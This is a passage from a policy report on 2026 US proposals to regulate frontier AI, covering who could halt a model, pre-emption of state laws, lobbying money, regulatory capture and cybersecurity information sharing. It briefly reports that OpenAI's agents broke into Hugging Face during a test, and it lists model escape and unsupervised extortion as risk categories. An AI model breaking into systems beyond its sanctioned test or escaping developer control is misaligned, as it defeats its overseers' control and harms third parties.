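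The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escaped its developer's control. Baker Botts pointed out that none of the incidents the leading companies had disclosed came near those figures. But the test is foreseeable risk, so the government could block a model before it caused any harm.

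The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same numbers as Anthropic's draft. The two proposals differ more in who decides to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model first and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department has to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop it, which suggests that the model stays in use until the judge agrees. If an AI agent were breaking into hospitals, a delay of a few days could matter a great deal. But a judge would be a useful check on a secretary who wanted to punish a company for political reasons.

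Anthropic has experienced the second problem. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's draft would prohibit every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The FRONTIER Act also has a clause like this, but a narrower one, which makes the secretary's order the only federal way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Each gives the government a new power but also limits the powers it might otherwise claim.

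Anthropic's draft lists fewer dangers too. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acts such as extortion or theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, if they cause harm on the same scale. Bullock called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that could reach further than either. Their draft would have created a duty of care, a legal obligation to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which cites Reuters. A company could have challenged the decision in federal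 court. Politico's sources said the drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The senators had not decided how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

Two other House bills would give security agencies the power to stop or delay a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that it applies to systems a company offers to others and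 to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

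| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Last reported stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce, by order | Imminent catastrophic risk | In House committee; Trahan rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable, imminent risk above set thresholds | Early private draft in November |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to court challenge | When it judges a model unsafe | Talks stalled in September |
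| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | In House committee |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, through its review | Before release | In House committees |

### November and December 2026

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December. In the Senate, Cruz had cancelled a committee session on the AI bill before the August recess. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by late September Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill. Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

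The negotiations changed after Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Sixteen days later, Trahan published an outline of a stronger FRONTIER Act. It would let officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards, expand independent verification, and keep stricter state laws in place. Politico reported that it would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to proceed without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

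Anthropic's bill was still an early private draft on 5 November, when Baker Botts described it as one of several competing proposals. Cruz was by then talking about common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lieu wanted his kill-switch bill passed before the session ended, but it was still in committee in late November. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Bills expire if they have not passed by the time the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

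Democratic majorities in Congress do not guarantee an AI law, because President Trump can veto it. He has resisted anything that might slow the industry down and has encouraged companies to regulate themselves through measures such as the voluntary White House accord of September.

### Pre-emption as the price of a federal law

Federal pre-emption, in which a US federal law overrides state laws, comes in two main forms. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more than the federal law does, while a federal floor overrides only weaker state rules. If Congress required an audit once a year and Massachusetts required an evaluation every four months, developers would have to comply with the Massachusetts rule under a floor but not under a ceiling.

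The industry wants pre-emption of state AI rules more than anything else from Congress, so safety advocates who support a strong federal law can offer it in return for companies accepting audits and incident reporting. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this clause targeted. States would have kept their laws on children, their own purchases of AI, and how businesses use AI.

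In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also opposed a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports, calling it "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

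The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. Sacha Haworth, who runs the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision in court to attack other state measures. After the sponsors narrowed the provision in July, Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

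The case for one national rule is partly about cost. CCIA's chief, Matt Schruers, argues that states could define AI products differently and impose conflicting requirements. His example was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he also said small companies would suffer most. CCIA's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimated that pre-emption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

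These arguments are weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general. California's law covers only companies that train frontier models, and only those with more than $500 million in revenue have to publish a safety framework, so it affects few small businesses. The three main state laws are also similar, partly because the same companies helped to write two of them. The better argument is that state laws could diverge in the future. If Massachusetts, Illinois and ten other states each required a different kind of audit, a developer's safety staff could spend a lot of their time answering the same questions in different formats. State laws also raise a question of fairness, because a model that somebody misuses in Ohio can harm people in Texas, and neither state's voters have a say in what California requires.

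The main argument for keeping state laws is that states have acted and Congress has not. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide Congress. States can also respond sooner when the technology changes, and he complained that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Yet he accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which the frontier laws address. He mostly objects to losing state control over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

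If a federal law cancelled state duties on the day it passed, but the Commerce Department took another year to write the rules and license the verifiers, developers might be accountable to nobody in the meantime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a research group that supports mandatory audits, praised the FRONTIER Act but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

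Civil-society groups took a harder line as the Senate talks faltered. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and AI safety groups. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could add to. Public Knowledge also signed, although it had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which still had a ceiling on catastrophic-risk rules.

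The letter's signatories and the industry both support audits, but they disagree about who should decide what counts as safe. Under the state laws, a company largely writes its own safety framework. In Illinois, an auditor checks whether the company follows that framework, so a company with a weak one could pass. The signatories wanted the government to write the standard. The FRONTIER Act is somewhere in between. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and a verification organization would judge the results at the largest companies.

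Anthropic's position on pre-emption is less clear. In June 2026 it wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Its October draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including California's. The two are consistent if the draft counts as a strong federal law, but its critics dispute that it does.

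### What the companies' money supported

Two rival groups of political committees fought over these questions in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour a light national framework. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group says it raised $125 million in the second half of that year. Its biggest named donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders each gave $12.5 million in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million. Public First supports stricter rules. Its backers include Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift in February 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

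NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gave the totals after the election:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed were in safe seats, which inflated its success rate. It lost some of its most expensive contests, including a Senate race in South Carolina. Public First backed fewer candidates, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won a House seat.

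The two groups spent the most against each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, which Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act, lost in June 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a count of official records by The Intercept that put the two groups' spending on him at $21.3 million, slightly less than the $23 million in the table. That was about two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries. Legislators elsewhere who were considering AI bills almost certainly noticed the spending, but they might also have noticed that $15 million of it supported Bores.

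OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act six months before a committee partly funded by its president helped to defeat the law's author. The Brockmans donated their own money, so the donations don't show what OpenAI wanted as a company. Still, a lawmaker who heard OpenAI's lobbyists praise state safety laws could reasonably have wondered which message to believe. The two messages became more consistent in September 2026. OpenAI backed federal audits that month, and Brockman pulled out of a further $25 million gift to the network, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

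Anthropic's spending matched its public position more closely, since it supported candidates who wanted stricter rules and Anthropic also asked Congress for them. But Public First helped elect the legislator who wrote California's law while Anthropic was circulating a bill that would override parts of that law. Stricter rules may also benefit Anthropic commercially, depending on how they distribute costs.

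By autumn both groups had pulled back. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and had $34 million left across its network. It plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. A candidate's position on pre-emption is likely to determine which of the two groups supports them.

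### Where developers agree

Developers have agreed most readily on disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the final version of New York's law and helped negotiate the one in Illinois. Agreement on audits came later. California dropped an audit requirement in 2025, but a year later OpenAI supported a federal one and Anthropic included one in its draft. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

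The leading developers have given up little by agreeing so far. They were already publishing safety frameworks before any state required it, so a disclosure law mainly obliges them to continue and makes their competitors do the same. An annual audit is a greater burden, but it doesn't delay a release unless somebody has the power to act on the auditor's findings. The dispute in Massachusetts suggests that support for audits weakens when they become more frequent and examine the models themselves.

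Liability and the power to stop a model put far more money at risk. SB 1047 included both and divided the industry, and New York's ban on unsafe releases was dropped during the governor's negotiations. But developers do not always reject such powers. Anthropic's draft would let a court halt the company's own models, though it limits that power with high thresholds and a short list of dangers, and leaves the decision to a judge.

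Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Google opposed Anthropic in Massachusetts, but neither Google nor Meta has been as visible in drafting the newer laws. Grande (2026) reported that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic separately repeated their calls for tighter rules on 30 November, citing their own decisions to hold back models that had failed safety standards. Calling for rules and voluntarily delaying models do not show whether the companies would accept an official's order to stop, and AP found it unclear in December how much oversight they would accept.

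## How the design of a rule decides who pays for it

Anthropic and OpenAI say they want outside audits, and both can easily afford them. A smaller competitor might not be able to, so a company that campaigns for a safety rule could be protecting the public, weakening its rivals, or both. The wording of the rule is better evidence than the company's stated reasons, because it determines which companies have to pay and how much.

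### Why a company might want a rule that costs it money

Suppose every AI developer must pay $5 million a year for a safety audit. The audit would cost 0.025% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year, 0.83% for one that earns $600 million, and 50% for a start-up that earns $10 million.

Economists call the strategy of making business more expensive for competitors "raising rivals' costs." Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive a competitor out. The predator loses money first and can only hope to recover it later. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if every rival stays in business, because the rivals sell less or charge more. They also noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that backs it.

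The sponsor can also gain from a rule that raises its own costs. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant company competes with many small ones, and it gains if a rule raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant company's average cost. Suppose a law requires developers to run a second model that checks every answer for dangerous content. The checks cost small developers $4 per thousand requests and the dominant developer $1, and the market price rises by $3. The dominant developer then earns $2 more per thousand requests, and its customers pay the difference through the higher price. Small developers can pass on more of their extra cost when customers cut back less in response to higher prices.

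The $5 million audit, by contrast, is a fixed cost. It does not raise the cost of serving each additional request, so it helps the sponsor mainly if it drives rivals out or keeps new ones from starting. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue would hardly close over $5 million. It might close over requirements that cost $100 million a year, or 17% of its revenue, but the larger developer would have to pay for them too. Even if it took over all its rival's sales and kept 20% of them as profit, it would gain only $120 million a year. The strategy is much more profitable when the sponsor already does what the rule requires, or when the rule would keep out many future rivals.

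### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture means shaping rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Economists associate the idea mainly with George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Stigler explained that an industry might prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies because subsidies attract newcomers who take a share of the money. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Industries also try to suppress substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. In the 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station but only 7,000 if they served two or more. A truck does the same damage to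 the road either way, but one that travels between two stations competes with the railway.

Captured rules can still have sincere supporters. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle recalled that when he worked for the government, some industry representatives feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and therefore profit when the law closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the same law on moral grounds, and their support makes it respectable.

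The two groups want different things from the details of a rule. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), pointed out that bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. His best example was a 1977 US law that required new coal-fired power plants, even those burning clean coal, to install scrubbers, which remove pollution from smoke. A limit on emissions would have let plants buy cleaner coal instead. The scrubber rule protected producers of dirty coal, and most environmental groups welcomed it.

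In AI, one person can be both the Baptist and the bootlegger, such as a researcher who sincerely fears a catastrophe and also owns shares in a company that would gain from the rule.

### What a threshold measures

A revenue threshold can reverse the effect of the $5 million audit. If the law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, both developers in the example pay. If the threshold is $1 billion, only the larger one pays, which favours its smaller rival. A threshold also creates a sudden jump in cost unless the law phases it in. With a $500 million threshold, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in revenue but owes $5 million for an audit.

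Legislators can also set the threshold by computing power or by what a model can do. The table shows how each kind of threshold would apply to four invented developers.

| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | More than 10^26 training operations | Dangerous abilities in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader: $20 billion in revenue, very large and dangerous model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
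| Business supplier: $600 million, mid-sized and harmless model | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Start-up: no revenue yet, very large and dangerous model | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Small lab: $30 million, mid-sized but dangerous model | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

Revenue shows roughly whether a company can afford to comply with a rule, but not whether its model is dangerous. A start-up with little revenue might have billions of dollars from investors. It would escape the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, which applies only to companies with both substantial revenue and high AI spending. Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two, so it would cover a start-up that spent enough on AI.

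Developers know how much computing power they have used before they release a model, and they cannot lower the figure by delaying sales. But computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Better training methods also let developers build dangerous models without reaching the threshold.

A capability threshold tracks the danger most closely, but somebody has to choose the tests. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter commentary from July 2026, pointed out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. The company might propose tests that its own models already pass.

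Legislators could use tests of how dangerous a model is to determine whether it needs an audit, and base the developer's share of the cost on its revenue. The small lab in the table would then need an audit, but the government could pay most of the $5 million.

### Duties that only some developers can meet

Suppose a law required every developer to be able to switch off all copies of its model. A company can do this only if it has kept the weights to itself, so the law would effectively ban open models. Sellers of closed models would benefit, because a free model is a substitute for a paid one.

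There can still be a good safety reason for stricter duties on open models, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. A law could require every developer to test, before release, what its model can do with its safeguards removed. Developers of open models would then face tighter limits only if the results were alarming.

Companies on both sides of this argument have money at stake. In 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, circulated an open letter in support of open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run those models. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reported that the biggest AI companies had signed the letter, except for Anthropic. Anthropic sells access to closed models.

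### The capture charge in 2026

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and coordinate, Aidan Gomez accused the leading developers of trying to form a cartel. Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that supplies AI to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting a few Silicon Valley companies write them, decide how fast the technology advances, and get relief from competition law. Two days later he said that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, as Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*.

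Gomez's most useful precedent concerns auditors. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three credit-rating firms whose ratings would count under its rules, and never published criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. They charged fees to the companies whose securities they rated, and later gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities.

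AI audits could develop in the same way. If the government licensed three auditors and each could examine two developers a year, a seventh developer would have to wait, however much it was willing to pay. Published criteria would let more auditors qualify, but they would not remove every conflict of interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleged in October 2026 that the evaluators Amodei prefers have ties to Anthropic.

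Committees that write technical standards also tend to favour large companies, which can send engineers to every meeting. A company with 30 employees may not be able to spare an engineer. In mid-2026 AI executives proposed to the G7, a group of seven large democracies, that governments share some oversight with companies through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the proposal if governments and civil society also took part and the standards were enforceable.

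Other critics questioned the companies' motives. Vice President JD Vance said their requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

Gomez has a commercial interest too. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own computers, and it has agreed to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the two together at about $20 billion. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) describes how they market themselves to governments that want AI without giving up control of it. Distrust of Silicon Valley helps that business. Gomez's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong about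 the rating agencies, just as Anthropic's interests don't make it wrong about catastrophic risk.

### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of the proposed laws can point out that the thresholds spare small companies, possibly including Gomez's. Cohere had reached $240 million in annual recurring revenue by early 2026, according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian*, less than half the $500 million at which California's main duties begin. This fits Stigler's finding that small companies often get better terms from government than their size would suggest. In 1959 the smallest American oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

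This reply is weaker for companies just above a threshold. Exempt companies may also have to pay for an audit if their customers insist on one. Rules written for safety have burdened smaller firms before. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller American banks to leave the market.

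A company can profit from a rule that binds it if the rule burdens its rivals more, so sponsors can't answer the capture charge just by saying that they would be bound too. The test is how much the rule would add to the sponsor's existing burden. AI Central argued that the companies which signed the White House accord in September 2026 already had all the controls it describes. If Congress made these controls compulsory, the signatories would spend little more, while competitors would have to build them from nothing. A power to halt dangerous models is different, because it would affect the companies with the most capable models first. The capture charge is therefore less convincing against Anthropic's draft, which includes a limited version of this power.

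Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubted that technology executives could form a cartel, because they are too competitive and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants no part in one. This is a reasonable response to the fear that companies will agree among themselves to hold back, but it doesn't address the fear of capture, because a law binds companies whether or not they get along.

A self-interested sponsor can still support a good rule. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that private interests often distort regulation but denies that the result is always worse than the original problem. If the audits in the example cost the industry $50 million a year and prevented $500 million in expected harm to outsiders, they would be worth having even if the largest developer also gained a few customers.

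### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

The chemical company DuPont helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that set international limits on the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). DuPont was the world's dominant producer of CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and air conditioners. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer, so they could harm people who had never bought products containing them.

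DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if they proved a threat to health, but it opposed controls for about another decade. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates DuPont's lobbying for a binding international agreement to 1986–88. In August 1986, DuPont and other American companies cautiously endorsed a near-freeze on emissions, according to Grist (2011). The treaty went further, requiring 50% cuts.

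DuPont still resisted deeper cuts after that. On 4 March 1988, its chairman told senators that the science did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as Greenpeace's critical account *Du Pont* records. Later that month, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) says this decision followed nearly two decades of evasion.

DuPont had a lot to gain from international rules on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that the rules offered DuPont and a few other producers new, more profitable markets for alternatives. According to *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, DuPont's executives also realised that limits on supply would raise the price of the CFCs they could still sell.

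A treaty would also bind foreign competitors. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the US government and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic CFC production. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, American companies would have been at a disadvantage if the United States had acted alone.

Historians disagree about how much each motive mattered. Smith dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, which contradicts the popular account that the company changed sides because they had just expired. Grist attributes the 1986 endorsement to scientific evidence and not to the availability of substitutes. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* instead emphasises progress on substitutes that began long before the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat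 of domestic regulation. The chairman's letter suggests that DuPont had no settled plan to profit from a ban, because such a plan would have given it little reason to argue against deeper cuts.

Whatever the motives, the treaty has ended 99% of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Governments achieved this with much stricter limits than the industry had first endorsed.

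A company that has invested in one improvement can also have a commercial reason to oppose the next. Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a newer group of coolants. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company then sought the US Environmental Protection Agency's help in holding off more environmentally friendly ones.

Unlike DuPont, AI developers have no safer replacement ready to sell. Under most of the proposed rules, they would keep selling the same models, so any commercial gain would have to come from weaker competition or greater public trust.

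### A test for bills that industry supports

A reader can ask these questions about any safety bill that an AI developer supports:

- What would the sponsor have to do that it doesn't do already?
- What share of revenue would compliance cost the sponsor, a mid-sized rival and a newcomer?
- Does the bill require a result, or a particular method that the sponsor already uses?
- If newcomers or makers of open models face stricter duties, does a greater danger justify the difference?
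- Can new auditors qualify under published criteria, and can people outside the industry change the standards?
- Would the bill prevent enough harm to be worth its cost even if the sponsor gained nothing?

A law based on the White House accord would do badly on the first question if AI Central is right about the signatories' existing controls. The FRONTIER Act does better because outside verifiers could demand records that the largest companies would probably prefer to keep private. The fifth question is harder to answer because the answer would depend heavily on how the Commerce Department chose verifiers to license.

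## What cybersecurity information sharing achieved

Developers can warn one another about attacks without a new law. Banks, power companies and hospitals have exchanged warnings through organized groups since around 2000, and proposals for an AI sharing center draw on their example. Auditors and academics have measured some of the results, which are less impressive than the number of warnings suggests.

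### How a warning travels

A threat indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as a malicious address, the fingerprint of a harmful file, or a pattern of account behaviour. Sharing one helps if the attacker uses the same server, file or method against somebody else. Suppose an employee at a bank opens a fake invoice that installs harmful software. A warning to other banks would go through these steps:

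1. Detection: the bank's security staff find the software, record its fingerprint and see which server it contacts.
2. Removal of private data: they delete the employee's name and any customer details, which other banks don't need.
3. Labelling: they mark the report under the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels run from red (only the people who receive it) through amber (their organisations and clients) and green (the wider security community) to clear (anyone).
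4. Sending: software writes the report in STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression), a standard format that different companies' security programs can read. It then sends the report by TAXII (Trusted Automated eXchange of Indicator Information), a standard method for computers to exchange such reports.
5. Checking: analysts at a sharing center look for mistakes, add what they know about the attacker and pass the report on.
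6. Blocking: other banks' systems refuse connections to the server, and their staff search for the same file.

The US government's automated exchange uses both standards, according to SANS, a security training company. Automation matters because a warning loses its value quickly. If an attacker targets 50 banks at a rate of five a day, a warning that every bank acts on after two days can protect 40 of them, while one they act on after ten days protects none.

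Attackers can also change their servers within minutes. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how hard they are for attackers to replace, in what he called the "Pyramid of Pain". File fingerprints and addresses are among the easiest to replace, and attackers' methods are the hardest. A description of a gang's methods therefore stays useful for longer than a list of the gang's current addresses, but somebody has to read the description and work out what to do.

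### From the 1998 directive to the 2015 Act

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged industry to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a body through which firms in one sector exchange information about security threats. Private companies owned most of the country's banks, power lines and telephone networks, so the government could not see many of the attacks on them. The directive left the design to industry but suggested borrowing from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which gathers reports of illness from across the country.

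Financial firms opened their own center, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Members could report an attack without revealing to competitors which firm had been attacked. In September 2012, when attackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic, the center raised its threat level and banks exchanged details of the attacks. Several banks' websites still went down, but banks attacked later had time to prepare.

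Companies still worried that sharing could get them sued. Passing on network traffic might break wiretap or privacy laws, and documents given to the government might become public. Two federal agencies said in a 2014 policy statement that competition law was unlikely to prevent properly designed sharing, but agency guidance only describes how an agency will enforce the law. Congress went further in December 2015 by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

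The Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, lets companies share threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government, whatever other laws say, as long as they do so for a cybersecurity purpose. It also gives them several protections:

- Liability: courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against private companies over sharing that followed the Act's rules.
- Disclosure: indicators given to the federal government are exempt from public-records requests, and companies keep their trade secret protection.
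- Antitrust: competitors can exchange indicators and help one another against cyber threats without violating competition law. This antitrust exemption, a statute that places specified conduct outside competition law, does not cover price-fixing, boycotts, customer lists or plans for future competition.
- Regulation: governments cannot use the indicators to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, although the indicators can inform new cybersecurity rules.

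In return, a company must remove any information it knows to be personal unless it directly relates to a threat. The U.S. Code also allows federal agencies to use indicators for some other purposes, including investigations of identity theft, espionage and serious threats to children. Privacy was one of the main concerns in 2015, but recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

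Recipients must also obey any lawful restriction that the sharing company attaches. This gives companies more reason to trust Traffic Light labels, which are otherwise only a convention.

The Act does little about free riding. It does not require companies to share indicators, and it does not let the federal government withhold indicators from companies that supply none. Federal agencies therefore cannot use the selective incentives that Olson thought large groups needed, but private centers can still set their own conditions for membership.

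### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown, and on 12 November Congress extended it to the end of January, according to McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed another extension on 3 February 2026. That extension ran to 30 September and applied retroactively to the gaps, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

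During the first lapse, companies could not know that Congress would later cover them. Mondaq's *Expiration Of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion*, a law firm's briefing, warned of lawsuits under wiretap laws and said companies might have to reassess antitrust risks case by case. The Congressional Research Service thought exchanges between companies might collapse without the Act's explicit permission. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the 2025 lapse seemed to have had little effect on sharing. This is weak evidence about what would happen if the Act expired for good, because the lapse lasted only six weeks and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the Act.

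The Act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but a temporary funding law extended it again, until 11 December (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The Senate version has no such extension.

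The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Paul wants any long extension to include limits on the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose past work he considers a threat to free speech. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on 1 November to keep the ten-year extension. According to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, by the start of December Congress had not agreed on the extension or on a funding measure that could include another short extension.

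### When sharing replaces a company's own spending

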